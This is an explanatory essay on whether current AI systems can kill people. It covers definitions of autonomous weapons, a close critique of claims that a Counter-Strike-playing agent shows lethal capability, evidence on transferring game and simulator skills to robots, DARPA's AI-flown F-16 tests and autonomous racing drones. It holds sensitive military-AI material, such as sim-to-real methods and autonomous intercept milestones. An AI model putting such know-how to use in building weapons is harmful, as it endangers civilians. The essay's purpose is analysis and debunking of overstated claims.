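# Can current AI systems kill people? Game-playing agents, real weapons and the argument about indiscriminate harm

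## What the question asks, and how an AI system can hurt someone

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does work people once thought needed a mind, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or steering a car. Some AI now runs inside weapons, and some helps officers choose what to attack. People still argue about whether AI can kill anyone today, and both sides have good arguments.

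Sceptics start from the fact that a program changes numbers inside a computer. Injuring somebody takes a vehicle, a bullet or an explosive, which people have to build, arm and maintain. The AI agents (programs that choose their own series of actions) that look most lethal operate in video games. In *A Chinese AI optimized for killing*, an online forum thread about software that plays the shooting game Counter-Strike, one commenter wrote that applying such work to the real world would take "enormous engineering effort", and that a military robot would be built on a very different foundation anyway. Evidence from the war in Ukraine gives the sceptics some support. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that a strike by a single small drone there still typically takes three to six people to carry out.

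The other camp replies that machines already fire on their own. An article in The Conversation states that lethal autonomous weapons "are already here". It cites Israel's Iron Dome, which can shoot down incoming rockets without human supervision, as well as robot sentries and drones that dive on their targets. The Future of Life Institute's *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here* makes the same claim. The person who started the Counter-Strike thread went further and argued that a killing machine is a much easier problem than a self-driving car, because it only has to do damage and its body is expendable. A driverless car has to get everyone home safely on every trip, while an attacker who doesn't care whom a machine hits or whether it comes back can use one that often fails.

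### Three different claims

Much of the quarrel comes from people using one sentence, "AI can kill", for three claims that need different evidence.

*AI has contributed to deaths.* Few people should dispute this claim. Summers and Coronado (2023), in *On Defining "Killer AI"*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, point to self-driving cars that have killed passengers and pedestrians. The claim holds even though nobody designed those cars to hurt people.

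*AI has selected and attacked a target with no person approving the attack.* This can be true without anyone dying. For example, Iron Dome's targets are rockets, and the Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searched for and destroyed enemy radar transmitters. There is less evidence of such attacks on people, and it is disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that the weapon was acting autonomously.

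*AI could kill many people without a capable state behind it.* This claim is a forecast about what a small group could do, and so far such forecasts have been early. A commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* pointed out that three years had passed since *Slaughterbots*, a campaign film about swarms of tiny assassin drones, despite all the talk of how cheap and feasible such weapons were. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, recalls in *What happens when war gets automated?* that forecasters on Metaculus had put odds on an autonomous assassination happening by 2025, and that the question resolved "no" in January of that year. Its staff still think the danger has moved closer, and they cite the new US Autonomous Warfare Command. That is odd evidence for what a small group could do, since the budget request for the Pentagon's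 autonomous warfare group was roughly $54 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to CSIS.

Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. If a sceptic shows that a Counter-Strike agent could not run a robot, that is not evidence about missile defence. Nor does a campaigner show what a terrorist could build by citing Iron Dome.

### From a computation to an injury

It takes five steps to get from a calculation to a wound. First, a machine has to *sense* its surroundings by turning light, sound or radio waves into numbers. Something then has to *recognise* what the numbers stand for, such as a truck, a person or a shadow. Something has to *decide* what to do about it, which for software only means that a calculation produces one output and not another. A vehicle or weapon then has to *move* into position despite wind, weight, mud and delay. Finally, it has to *deliver force* by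 hitting a body with something fast, heavy or explosive. An error in one step affects the steps after it, so a perfectly aimed weapon can still kill the wrong person if the target was misrecognised.

In most drone strikes today, people still carry out several of these steps. CSIS lists the crew for a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission as a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. The pilot flies the drone with automated help.

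A video game handles most of the chain for its players. Movement is simple because a key press always shifts the character in the same way. To deliver force, the game works out whether a shot hit and lowers a number. Sensing takes little work because the picture arrives with no dirt on the lens and no enemy jamming the signal. Recognition is harder for an agent that works from the screen, since it has to pick figures out from walls, but the figures come from a small set of drawn models and no bystanders wander through. The sceptical commenter in the Counter-Strike thread stressed that the maps never change and that commands translate cleanly into movement. The agent mostly has to decide when to turn, aim and fire, and its makers can restart the game as often as they like. Engineers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the performance a system loses when it moves from a simulated world to the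 real one.

This is a strong argument against reading a game score as a military capability, but a weaker argument that lethal machines are far away, because their makers don't have to start with a game-playing agent. Armies already own machines that sense, move and deliver force, so the software only has to decide how to act on what the machine senses. How hard that is depends heavily on whether the maker cares who gets hit.

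### Three routes to harm, and what counts as "killer AI"

An AI system can reach a human body by three routes.

The most direct way an AI system can hurt someone is through a machine it controls, such as a driverless car or an armed drone. All five steps can then happen without a person involved.

Software can also hurt someone through a person who acts on its output. For example, an officer may approve a strike from a computer-generated list, which other people and machines then carry out. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that such targeting may move too fast for the people who are supposed to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The person who acts may also be the person harmed. Summers and Coronado discuss Molly Russell, a girl who took her own life in 2017. The coroner's inquest found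 that recommendation software had filled her social media with romanticised material about self-harm before her death.

The remaining way an AI system can hurt someone is by helping to design a weapon. The software does its part before any attack begins, and the finished weapon may contain no AI. The Mercatus brief gives the example of an experiment in which a researcher set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic compounds and got 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. To hurt anyone, people would still have had to make one of the compounds and use it, and it might not have worked as predicted.

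Summers and Coronado try to cover all of this with one definition. A killer AI is any system built on AI methods that "directly" causes injury or death, whether its makers intended that or it came about "by circumstance". The words "by circumstance" include the car that nobody meant as a weapon. The word "directly" is harder to apply, so they divide AI systems into two kinds. *Physical* systems have AI built into hardware and can act on their surroundings. *Virtual* systems are the programs inside such hardware, as well as programs not built to act on the physical world, such as a social media feed.

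A physical system can harm someone directly, without any further human action. For a virtual system, Summers and Coronado count "subsequent reactions", the human actions between the system's output and the injury. An action counts only if it requires its own decision and depends on the one before it, so making a chemical weapon counts once, however many errands it involves, and using it counts again. They hold the system directly responsible if the number of reactions is below a threshold. A single reaction is always below it. The threshold rises with the severity of the possible harm, from injury to a few people to death for many, and Summers and Coronado leave the exact numbers to a panel of developers, academics and legislators.

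Suppose a route planner directs a car into a flooded crossing and someone drowns. In a driverless taxi, the planner is part of a physical system and the harm is direct. On a driver's phone, it is a virtual system, but the harm still counts as direct because the driver's turn of the wheel is only one reaction. Counting reactions ignores the fact that the driver could see the water. If a passenger reads the directions aloud, there are arguably two reactions. The same software, mistake and death then may or may not count as direct harm, depending on how many reactions are allowed, which nobody has specified.

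So the counting is unreliable, especially in the most important case, where a person approves a strike and may have reviewed it carefully or not at all. The distinction between physical and virtual is more reliable, and it raises the useful question of who or what supplied the movement and the force.

### Autonomous weapons, people in the loop, and telling targets apart

The most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which describes a weapon that, once someone has switched it on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" here means attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version said "human operator", but the change matters little because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. In June 2026, President Trump ordered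 an update to the directive within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), but no new text seems to have become public by early December. Governments have never agreed on a common definition.

The Pentagon distinguishes this class from *semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of a certain model" doesn't. A missile that steers itself over the last stretch towards a target its operator picked is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its steering.

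A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve each attack before it happens. A human *on* the loop watches and can step in to stop the machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the two phrases to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although many people believe it does. The Pentagon's directive calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them.

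The same machine can also belong to either category. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Whether a given drone is an autonomous weapon may therefore depend on an order or a setting, which photographs of the wreckage would not show.

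Writers also apply different standards for autonomy. CSIS says in one passage that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy aboard the drone itself, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The two statements are consistent only if the first uses a higher standard, and it seems to require a drone that plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds its target and chooses how to strike. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a system select and attack targets.

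None of these definitions requires that the weapon pick the right target. Doing so takes *discrimination*, the ability to tell lawful targets from everyone and everything else, and its difficulty depends heavily on the place. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) contrasts the open sky, where a sensor can easily sort the few objects present, with a street in a city at war, where a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that more data will not close this gap, because the task requires judging intent. But people also fail at discrimination. As a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised fire on the wrong location after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all agreed, and two Rangers were wounded. He grants that software flagging contradictions might have helped him.

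What a weapon targets matters as much as the terrain. The essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* treats weapons aimed at crewed military vehicles as less worrying than weapons aimed at people, because they are much more likely to hit a lawful target. Landmines do not discriminate at all. According to The Conversation, they have killed or injured at least 5,000 soldiers and civilians a year since 2015, yet the Pentagon's directive does not cover them. Indiscriminate killing without a human decision on each victim is an old problem that does not require AI.

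### Written rules, learned patterns and the word "AI"

Software can make decisions in two ways. In *rule-based* software, a programmer writes explicit rules, such as "if a radar signal has these properties, steer towards it." Anyone with access to the program can read the rules and work out what might trigger them by mistake. In *learned* software, the programmer supplies examples and a training procedure, and the program ends up with statistical patterns that nobody wrote.

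Summers and Coronado illustrate learning with a program that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. It might learn to use the shape of the pupils, upright slits for cats and circles for dogs, and then misclassify a cat in a dim room because its pupils have widened. Real programs combine hundreds or thousands of features, many of which no person would recognise. The Conversation gives a military example, in which a program is trained to find tanks in satellite images, but every training picture happens to have soldiers standing around the tank. The program may then mistake a civilian vehicle passing through a military blockade for a tank. Designers want learned software for streets and treelines because it can handle scenes for which nobody could write rules, but its mistakes are harder to foresee.

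News reports call both kinds "AI". A weapon can meet the Pentagon's definition of autonomous without containing any learned software, so the directive has separate requirements for systems "incorporating AI capabilities". *Defining Autonomy* would extend the term "autonomous weapon" to the command software that assigns targets to many drones at once. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), the label traditionally covered even weapons that people operated remotely with some AI assistance, or that were autonomous only within a very narrow scope, while newer designs leave much more of the decision to the machine. Just Security observes that contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms win the contract. A headline about an "AI drone" may therefore refer to a drone that found and selected its own target, or to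 one that held its course for the last few seconds after a pilot had selected the target.

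## The Counter-Strike agent and the argument over what it showed

The program behind the forum quarrel plays Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a 2012 team shooting game that had around 20 million players a month. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) describes how Tim Pearce and Jun Zhu built it. Pearce started the project at the University of Cambridge and continued it at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where Zhu also worked.

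### How the agent learned to play

Earlier research on shooting games mostly used titles from the 1990s, such as Doom, which researchers can run at thousands of frames a second. Speed matters because reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to gain a numerical reward, can require a great deal of play. A program for the strategy game Dota 2 needed about 45,000 years of it. Counter-Strike runs only in real time, so Pearce and Zhu used behavioural cloning, in which a program is trained to copy recorded human actions.

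They got the recordings by joining public matches as spectators. A script saved the watched player's view 16 times a second and worked out from other game data which keys the player must have pressed. If the ammunition count fell, for example, the player had fired. The first version of the paper used 4 million frames, or about 70 hours of play, while Pearce and Zhu's NeurIPS conference abstract gives 5.5 million, or 95 hours. They then trained the agent further on a few hours of clean recordings from a player in the game's top 10 percent. The training took about eight days in all on several graphics cards and one machine running the game, which Pearce and Zhu call modest hardware.

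The finished agent receives only the middle of the screen, shrunk to 180 by 80 pixels. It gets no sound and no list of enemy positions. Sixteen times a second, it outputs which movement keys to press, whether to jump, reload or fire, and how far to move the mouse.

Pearce and Zhu tested it in two modes. In *deathmatch*, two teams shoot at each other, and anyone who dies comes back at a random spot. In *aim training*, the player stands fixed in the middle of a bare map with unlimited ammunition, and unarmed enemies run towards it. It cannot die. They measured kills per minute, and in deathmatch also the kill/death ratio, which is the number of kills for each of the agent's own deaths. They wanted both numbers because a player who took only the safest fights could have a fine ratio and hardly kill anyone. The first version of the paper gives these results:

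| Setting | Agent, kills per minute | Agent, kill/death ratio | Strong human, kills per minute | Strong human, kill/death ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim training | 26.25 | – | 33.21 | – |
| Deathmatch, easy built-in opponents | 3.26 | 1.95 | 14.00 | 11.67 |
| Deathmatch, medium built-in opponents | 2.67 | 1.25 | 7.80 | 4.33 |
| Deathmatch, human opponents | 0.50 | 0.26 | 4.27 | 2.34 |

The agent was slightly better than the game's built-in medium opponents, which follow hand-written rules and managed 1.97 kills a minute, but much worse than a good human player. It lost most long-range fights because distant enemies are hard to pick out in such a small picture. It often searched one area, went through a door, paused, and came back to search the first area again, which Pearce and Zhu attributed to training it on clips of only four seconds. It also shot at chickens, as human players do.

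### What the reward formula did

*A Chinese AI optimized for killing*, the thread on the forum LessWrong, opens its case with a formula from the paper:

r = 1.0K − 0.5D − 0.02F

K is 1 if the agent has just killed someone, D is 1 if it has just died, and F is 1 if it has just fired a shot. Each is otherwise 0. The person who started the thread read the formula as three ranked laws, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics: the agent must kill, must protect itself unless that conflicts with killing, and must save ammunition unless that conflicts with either.

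The formula contains no ranking. It adds up weights that trade off against each other, so two deaths cancel one kill, and so do fifty shots. More importantly, it did not teach the agent to play. Behavioural cloning adjusts a program until its outputs match what the recorded players did, and no reward enters into that. Pearce and Zhu used the formula to train an extra output that estimates how well things are likely to go from a given moment:

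v(t) = r(t) + 0.995 × v(t+1)

Each later frame counts for slightly less, so a kill about nine seconds away is worth half as much as one now. The researchers trained this estimate "with the view to improving the agent via rewards in future work". The agent didn't use the estimate to choose its actions, though it may have affected them indirectly because it shared a network with the outputs that controlled play.

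The scores support this. Against human players the agent died 3.85 times per kill. With 1.0 point gained for each kill and 0.5 lost for each death, it averaged about −0.9 points per kill, before any deduction for shots. An agent that had learned to maximise the formula could have scored higher by hiding.

The thread's title does have some basis, though. Pearce and Zhu selected for killing, in the game's sense of the word, in two ways. They deliberately showed the program more of the clips of human play that contained kills, and they used kills per minute to decide when to stop training and so which version of the agent to keep.

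### Thirty kills an hour

The LessWrong post claims that even this primitive agent "can kill at the rate of 30 humans per hour" while fighting skilled, armed people. It concludes that slightly cleverer machines, if mass-produced, might "decimate entire cities" within hours.

The figure is the 0.50 kills a minute from the table, multiplied by 60. It comes from three ten-minute sessions, so the agent killed roughly 15 opponents in the whole test. Those opponents may not have been skilled. The game matches players by rating, and Pearce and Zhu presumed that their account had a low rating because they had used it mainly for watching.

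A player's kill rate depends on how many deadly fights it gets into and what share of them it wins. At a kill-to-death ratio of 0.26, thirty kills an hour means about 115 deaths an hour. That is 145 deadly fights an hour, or one every 25 seconds, and the agent won about one in five. Its kill rate stayed up because the game kept supplying fights.

Both the agent and its opponents respawned after being killed. The other team had only ten players, so thirty kills an hour means killing each of them three times on average. Without respawning, the count could never have passed ten. The agent survived for about half a minute at a time and averaged about a quarter of a kill per life, so a machine with only one life would usually have been destroyed without killing anyone. The map also packed twenty players into a small area, all hunting for each other.

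The agent also ran across the map without using fuel or breaking down. It got stuck about once every three or four minutes, but after three seconds without moving it switched to more random key presses to get free. A robot wedged against a parked car might not get free so easily.

On a real street, people who hear shooting run away or lock themselves indoors, and those killed aren't replaced. But most people can't shoot back, so a machine would last longer than the agent did. The true rate could be lower or higher than thirty, and we can't tell which from the game. The strong human player in the table made 256 kills an hour against other people in the game, and nobody treats that as an estimate of how many people one man with a rifle could kill in a town.

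The step from thirty kills an hour to whole cities is weaker still. Killing one person in ten in a city of a million would mean killing 100,000 people, and with the agent's record against human players, the attacker would lose about 385,000 machines. Unarmed residents would destroy far fewer, but then the forecast no longer rests on the Counter-Strike result, and the argument that cheap weapons threaten cities needs evidence about weapons.

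### The argument over transfer

Critics in the thread called the post alarmist and said the work was ordinary games research. One compared the title to calling AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war strategy game StarCraft II, "a Western AI optimized for strategic warfare". Critics also pointed to VizDoom, a research version of Doom in which agents had been shooting at each other in competitions for years.

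The author accepted the AlphaStar comparison but used it to support their own argument, citing a NATO report on using AlphaStar's techniques to support military decision-makers. This is a fair reply, because armies do read games research. But supporting a commander's decisions could cause harm in a different way from controlling a robot, and the report's title doesn't show that a game agent can handle a gun.

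The author also thought the paper made it likely that China was already working on fully autonomous weapons, because Tsinghua does AI research for the Chinese military. China may well be doing so, but the paper is poor evidence for it. Pearce and Zhu released their code and data publicly, and a university with military contracts also does much other work.

The paper supports the critics' technical point about fixed maps. All the deathmatch results in the table come from a single map, with the agent always on the same team and carrying the same rifle. When Pearce and Zhu put an agent trained only on public matches into the unfamiliar aim-training map, it managed 1.05 kills a minute and kept aiming at a ledge near the floor. The new map had the same graphics and controls, and a real street would be a far bigger change. However, further training on just 40 minutes of recorded expert play on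 that map raised the score to 26.25 kills a minute.

One of the post's three replies was that Counter-Strike is much closer to a real battlefield than Doom or Super Mario, so the transfer should be easier. That compares the games with each other but doesn't show that Counter-Strike is close enough to a battlefield for skills to transfer. Better graphics make a game look more realistic, but they don't make its movement or injuries more realistic. Pearce and Zhu report that the agent could tell teammates from enemies, but everyone in the game who isn't a teammate is a fair target, and the nearest thing to bystanders was the chickens.

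The fixed turret is a better argument. The author wrote that aim training already resembles a gun on a stand, so with suitable software in between, "the exact same agent" could shoot down moving targets in reality. A turret avoids the hardest part of the critics' objection because it doesn't have to navigate. But the agent got its 26 kills a minute against unarmed figures that ran towards it across an empty map. Using the agent this way would also be rather pointless, because someone who already has a working turret needs software that finds people in a camera picture, and a program that imitates the mouse movements of Counter-Strike players is a roundabout way to get it.

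The last reply was that the agent had been surprisingly cheap to make, and that improving a mid-quality shooter to superhuman level would be "trivial". The first claim is correct, but the data cost little because millions of people play Counter-Strike on public servers where a script can record their play, and nobody has a comparable archive for a real weapon. Pearce and Zhu note that perfect aim takes only simple geometry if a program can read the enemies' positions from the game's own data, but no such list of positions exists outside the game. Imitating people wouldn't produce superhuman skill either, since a cloned agent can do only about as well as the players it learned from.

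So the critics made the stronger case about this agent. They said less about whether somebody could build a crude weapon without it, and the author's aside that killing is easier than driving doesn't depend on Counter-Strike.

### What game-playing agents can do now

The thread's picture of game AI is partly out of date, because AlphaStar and the Counter-Strike agent each played one game and newer agents play many. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent that acts only by moving the mouse, clicking and pressing keys, so it can work in any ordinary computer game without special adaptation. *NitroGen* (2026) presents an open model that also plays many games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems and also describes PUBG Ally, an AI teammate already available to players of the shooting game PUBG. A language model picks its goals, and a faster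 program handles the movement and shooting.

Agents can also keep at a task for much longer. *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, October 2026) reported that four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon had finished Minecraft in just over a day, for about $520. The agents wrote 2,783 small programs to control their characters, using commands that handled most of the seeing and steering for them. The result is therefore good evidence about planning, but weak evidence about whether agents could see and move through a robot's camera and motors.

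According to the survey, training agents on a wider range of game worlds helps them in similar worlds but does little for them in very different ones. Skill with the controls carries over best, but a real machine on a street has different controls from a game.

The other result concerns speed. Many tests pause the game while the model computes its next move. When the game kept running, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost 34.5 points on average and fell to 17.6, while a much smaller model trained on gameplay lost only 4.4 and finished ahead, at 29.5. In a separate test, GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response. In that time, the Counter-Strike agent would have acted 300 times and, against human players, used up more than half of an average life. Large general models are therefore poorly suited to shooting in a fast fight, but PUBG Ally already shows a way around this by letting the slow model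 choose goals and having a faster system do the shooting.

### From games to robots

Some of what agents learn from games has carried over to real robots. In the best-documented case, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, trained a model on about 1,300 hours of play from 20 games, including Counter-Strike 2, several other shooters, and farming and truck-driving games. They then trained it on 208 demonstrations with a robot arm and had it try to put a blue cube into a white box. It succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts, against 21 for the same model without the game training, a difference that could easily be luck.

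Their simulated tests give stronger support. On a standard set of handling tasks, success rose from 84.8 to 96.6 percent when the model was first trained on recordings of people playing games. They tested navigation, the skill a mobile weapon would need most, only in simulation.

Choi and colleagues also explain that they used games because the data takes far less labor to collect. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in a month, while a robot dataset of similar size took 50 people at 13 institutions a year. This partly supports the LessWrong author's point about low cost, but the robot arm still needed its own demonstrations. Even moving between shooters took some adjustment. A program they had trained to infer players' actions from video misjudged the size of mouse movements by a factor of more than three in Battlefield 6, a game it hadn't seen, until they calibrated it on a short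 stretch of that game.

Investors are betting that the approach will go further. General Intuition, which trains models on clips of people playing games, raised $320 million in June 2026, according to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026). Its chief executive claims that the models can act in real time in places they have never encountered (Takahashi, 2026, *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*). Silicon Canals describes a demonstration in which a model trained entirely on games ran a four-legged robot after brief further training. If that works outside a demonstration, getting a robot to walk where it should will take much less than the "enormous engineering effort" that the sceptic expected.

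Engineers can also avoid much of the transfer problem by making the robot's task look like a computer program. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) describes software that shows an agent's view of a physical environment on a screen, with controls to click. Using this software, an agent built for ordinary computer work won prizes in four competitions for embodied AI (AI that acts through a body), with no tuning for any of them. Engineers can evidently build clean controls for tasks outside games, although the critics in the thread had assumed that such controls exist only in games. The software can't prevent physical problems such as a wheel slipping.

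None of these projects involved a weapon, and apparently nobody has used Pearce and Zhu's agent outside Counter-Strike. Choi and colleagues converted Pearce and Zhu's recordings to their own format and released them again, but they list them separately from the games they used to train the model that controlled the arm.

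## Simulated dogfights and drone races taken to real aircraft

Some skills learned in simulators carry over to real aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, started with simulated dogfights in 2020 and now has AI flying fighter jets. Over the same years, university teams trained small drones that beat champion human pilots in real races. Neither effort involved attacking anyone, but both test the sceptics' view that an AI that wins in a simulator is far from working in a real machine.

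Engineers begin in a simulator because letting a program learn by trial and error in a real fighter jet would be too risky. According to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), data from real military aircraft are also scarce, expensive and often classified, and an agent keeps more of what it learned when moved to a real aircraft if the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons closely match the real ones.

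### Why skills get lost outside the simulator

A simulator can give a program the exact position of everything, but real sensor readings are noisy and sometimes badly wrong. Real machines also react late. At 100 kilometres an hour a drone covers nearly three metres in a tenth of a second, so a program that acts on an old image may steer for a gap it has already passed. Simulators also leave out some of the physics, such as how air behaves around a drone in a tight turn, and the real place may look unlike anything in the training images.

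*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands dealt with most of these problems in a racing drone. The team used a method called domain randomisation, varying the simulated drone's motors, drag and response times between practice flights so that the program couldn't come to depend on any exact value and the real drone became one more variation. They changed most of these values by 40 percent or more. They also varied the pictures used to teach the drone to spot the gates on a race track. They pasted gates onto photographs of warehouses, car parks and empty halls, altered the colours, and used seven artificial images for every real one.

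They also corrected the software with data from real flights. The drone's camera sat on a flexible mount, and crashes often shifted its angle. After a crash or repair, the team flew the track with one of their more cautious programs. Their software then compared where the gates appeared in the pictures with where they should have appeared, and adjusted the assumed camera angle until the two matched as closely as possible.

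Simulated race times closely matched the real ones, but simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator didn't accurately reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its own position. In the simulator, every version of the program finished about 90 percent of its flights. On the real track, the version that won the time trial crashed in two of seven flights. Both times, the drone had turned so hard that its acceleration sensor reached its limit and gave false readings. Seven flights are too few to give a reliable crash rate, but the cause of the crashes matters because a simulator contains only the problems its makers thought to include. A weapon's failure rate is therefore the least trustworthy of its simulated results.

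### A 5–0 win with perfect information

In the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, a program from Heron Systems flew a simulated F-16 against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset and steered with a joystick. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the program won all five rounds and that Banger never fired a shot. Against other teams' programs, Heron's had scored 213 kills and lost its own simulated aircraft 16 times.

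The rules explain part of the score. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe them from the side of the runner-up, which they built at Lockheed Martin. The simulator gave each program its opponent's position, speed and orientation, with no sensor noise, and the program could adjust its controls 50 times a second. Neither plane really fired. A plane did damage by keeping its opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away, inside a narrow cone extending from its own nose. The damage depended only on the distance d, in feet:

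damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

An opponent at 500 feet took damage at a rate of 1 per second, and an opponent at 1,750 feet took damage at half that rate. A plane also lost if it descended to 1,000 feet above the ground. A round that lasted five minutes was a draw.

A program that always has its opponent's position can keep its aircraft's nose on the target very precisely, and Aviation Week's *DARPA* lists this perfect information among the caveats to the result. The human pilot had to look for the other plane through a headset. Pope and colleagues' program also beat a graduate of the Air Force's elite weapons course 5–0, so the result didn't depend on Heron's design, but it may have depended on the simulator, which gave both programs the same advantage.

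The programs could also fly in ways that no one would allow in a real jet. According to Defense News (2024), they hadn't yet learned the safety limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft, or the rules for combat training. Justin Mock, who commentated on the trials, fairly summarized the result to Breaking Defense (2020): "in this limited area, in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works".

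### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA moved to a real aircraft in December 2022, 28 months after the final. It used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other planes. Software from four teams took turns flying it, making 12 test flights in 16 days, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The opponents and weapons were still simulated, and a safety pilot was on board to take over if needed. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the program's manager reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results. He added that using the X-62A had let the program skip a planned stage with smaller aircraft, saving at least a year.

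In September 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. The Air Force's test team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off. But Kohler also reports that people changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software between the 21 test flights.

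Neither Kohler nor DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) gives a score for these dogfights, so the flights are no evidence that a learned program can beat a human pilot in the air, as Heron's did in simulation. They are good evidence that such a program can fly a fighter safely at close quarters. FlightGlobal reported that the AI was again reacting to a simulated threat when Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024, with a safety pilot in the back seat.

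*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one team needed only six months to train a new kind of program and fly it live, but that the X-62A still didn't use real-world sensors. The software presumably received its opponent's position by some easier route, as programs had in the 2020 simulator.

The Air Force removed that help in April 2026. In a series of tests called HAVE HEAT, the AI used live data from an infrared sensor on the X-62A to find and intercept a real aircraft. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* identifies the target as a T-38 training jet. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. An intercept here means flying to meet the target, and neither account mentions a real or simulated shot. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems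 Upgrades* reports that engineers finished all the ground testing for these flights and a parallel series within three months.

The program took 28 months to go from the simulated final to AI control of a real jet, and 68 months to reach an interception guided by the jet's own sensor. Some of the difference must come from budgets and priorities, since the X-62A had to wait for an upgrade. Still, flying transferred from simulation fairly early and flying by the aircraft's own sensors came much later, which fits what the Delft team found.

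The work has spread beyond a single test aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI had flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, one of several that the Air Force has converted. The kit controls the aircraft and its sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit, watches the AI, and can take back control with a switch. An air force could in principle convert the fighters it already owns, but only governments have that option.

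### Racing drones leave the laboratory

Small drones have made similar progress at far lower cost. At the first regular competition for autonomous racing drones, in 2016, the top speed was 0.6 metres per second, slower than a walk. In 2019, a drone from Delft won a $1 million contest averaging 6.8 metres per second, though human racers were still faster.

In 2022, Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, became the first to beat human champions at racing. It won several races against champion-level pilots on an indoor track and set the fastest time. Its developers had trained its controller in simulation, then used motion-capture cameras, which tracked the drone's exact position from around the room, to measure the errors in its own sensing. They published the work in *Nature* in 2023.

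Motion capture made a large difference to the drones' performance. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that Zurich's drones were much faster than the expert pilots when they used motion capture, but that with only onboard sensors they showed it was "possible" to win. *On Your Own* (2025) reports a similar result for a different racing system, which outperformed professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it.

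A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned outside positioning systems at every stage. The organisers supplied the drones and allowed one camera on each. The track, in a hall 100 metres long, had 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, and each race was two laps. The Delft team's drone reached about 100 kilometres an hour and knocked out three human world champions in a row. Its best official time was 16.59 seconds, and the fastest recorded human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14 seconds.

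The contest was perhaps less one-sided than those times suggest. The results show a cross instead of a time for all three beaten pilots, and for the drone as well in the final. A cross presumably means that the racer didn't complete the course, so at least the final may have been decided by who crashed later. The drone was clearly faster than the humans, but not clearly more reliable. The Delft team's most dependable program, which was also their slowest, finished 38 of 43 flights.

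Nobody steered the drone during a race, but between races people repaired it, recalibrated the camera, trained new versions of the program and chose which one to fly. Their skill made a large difference. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team that reached the podium at the same event, although its top speed in the main time trial was only 43.2 kilometres an hour.

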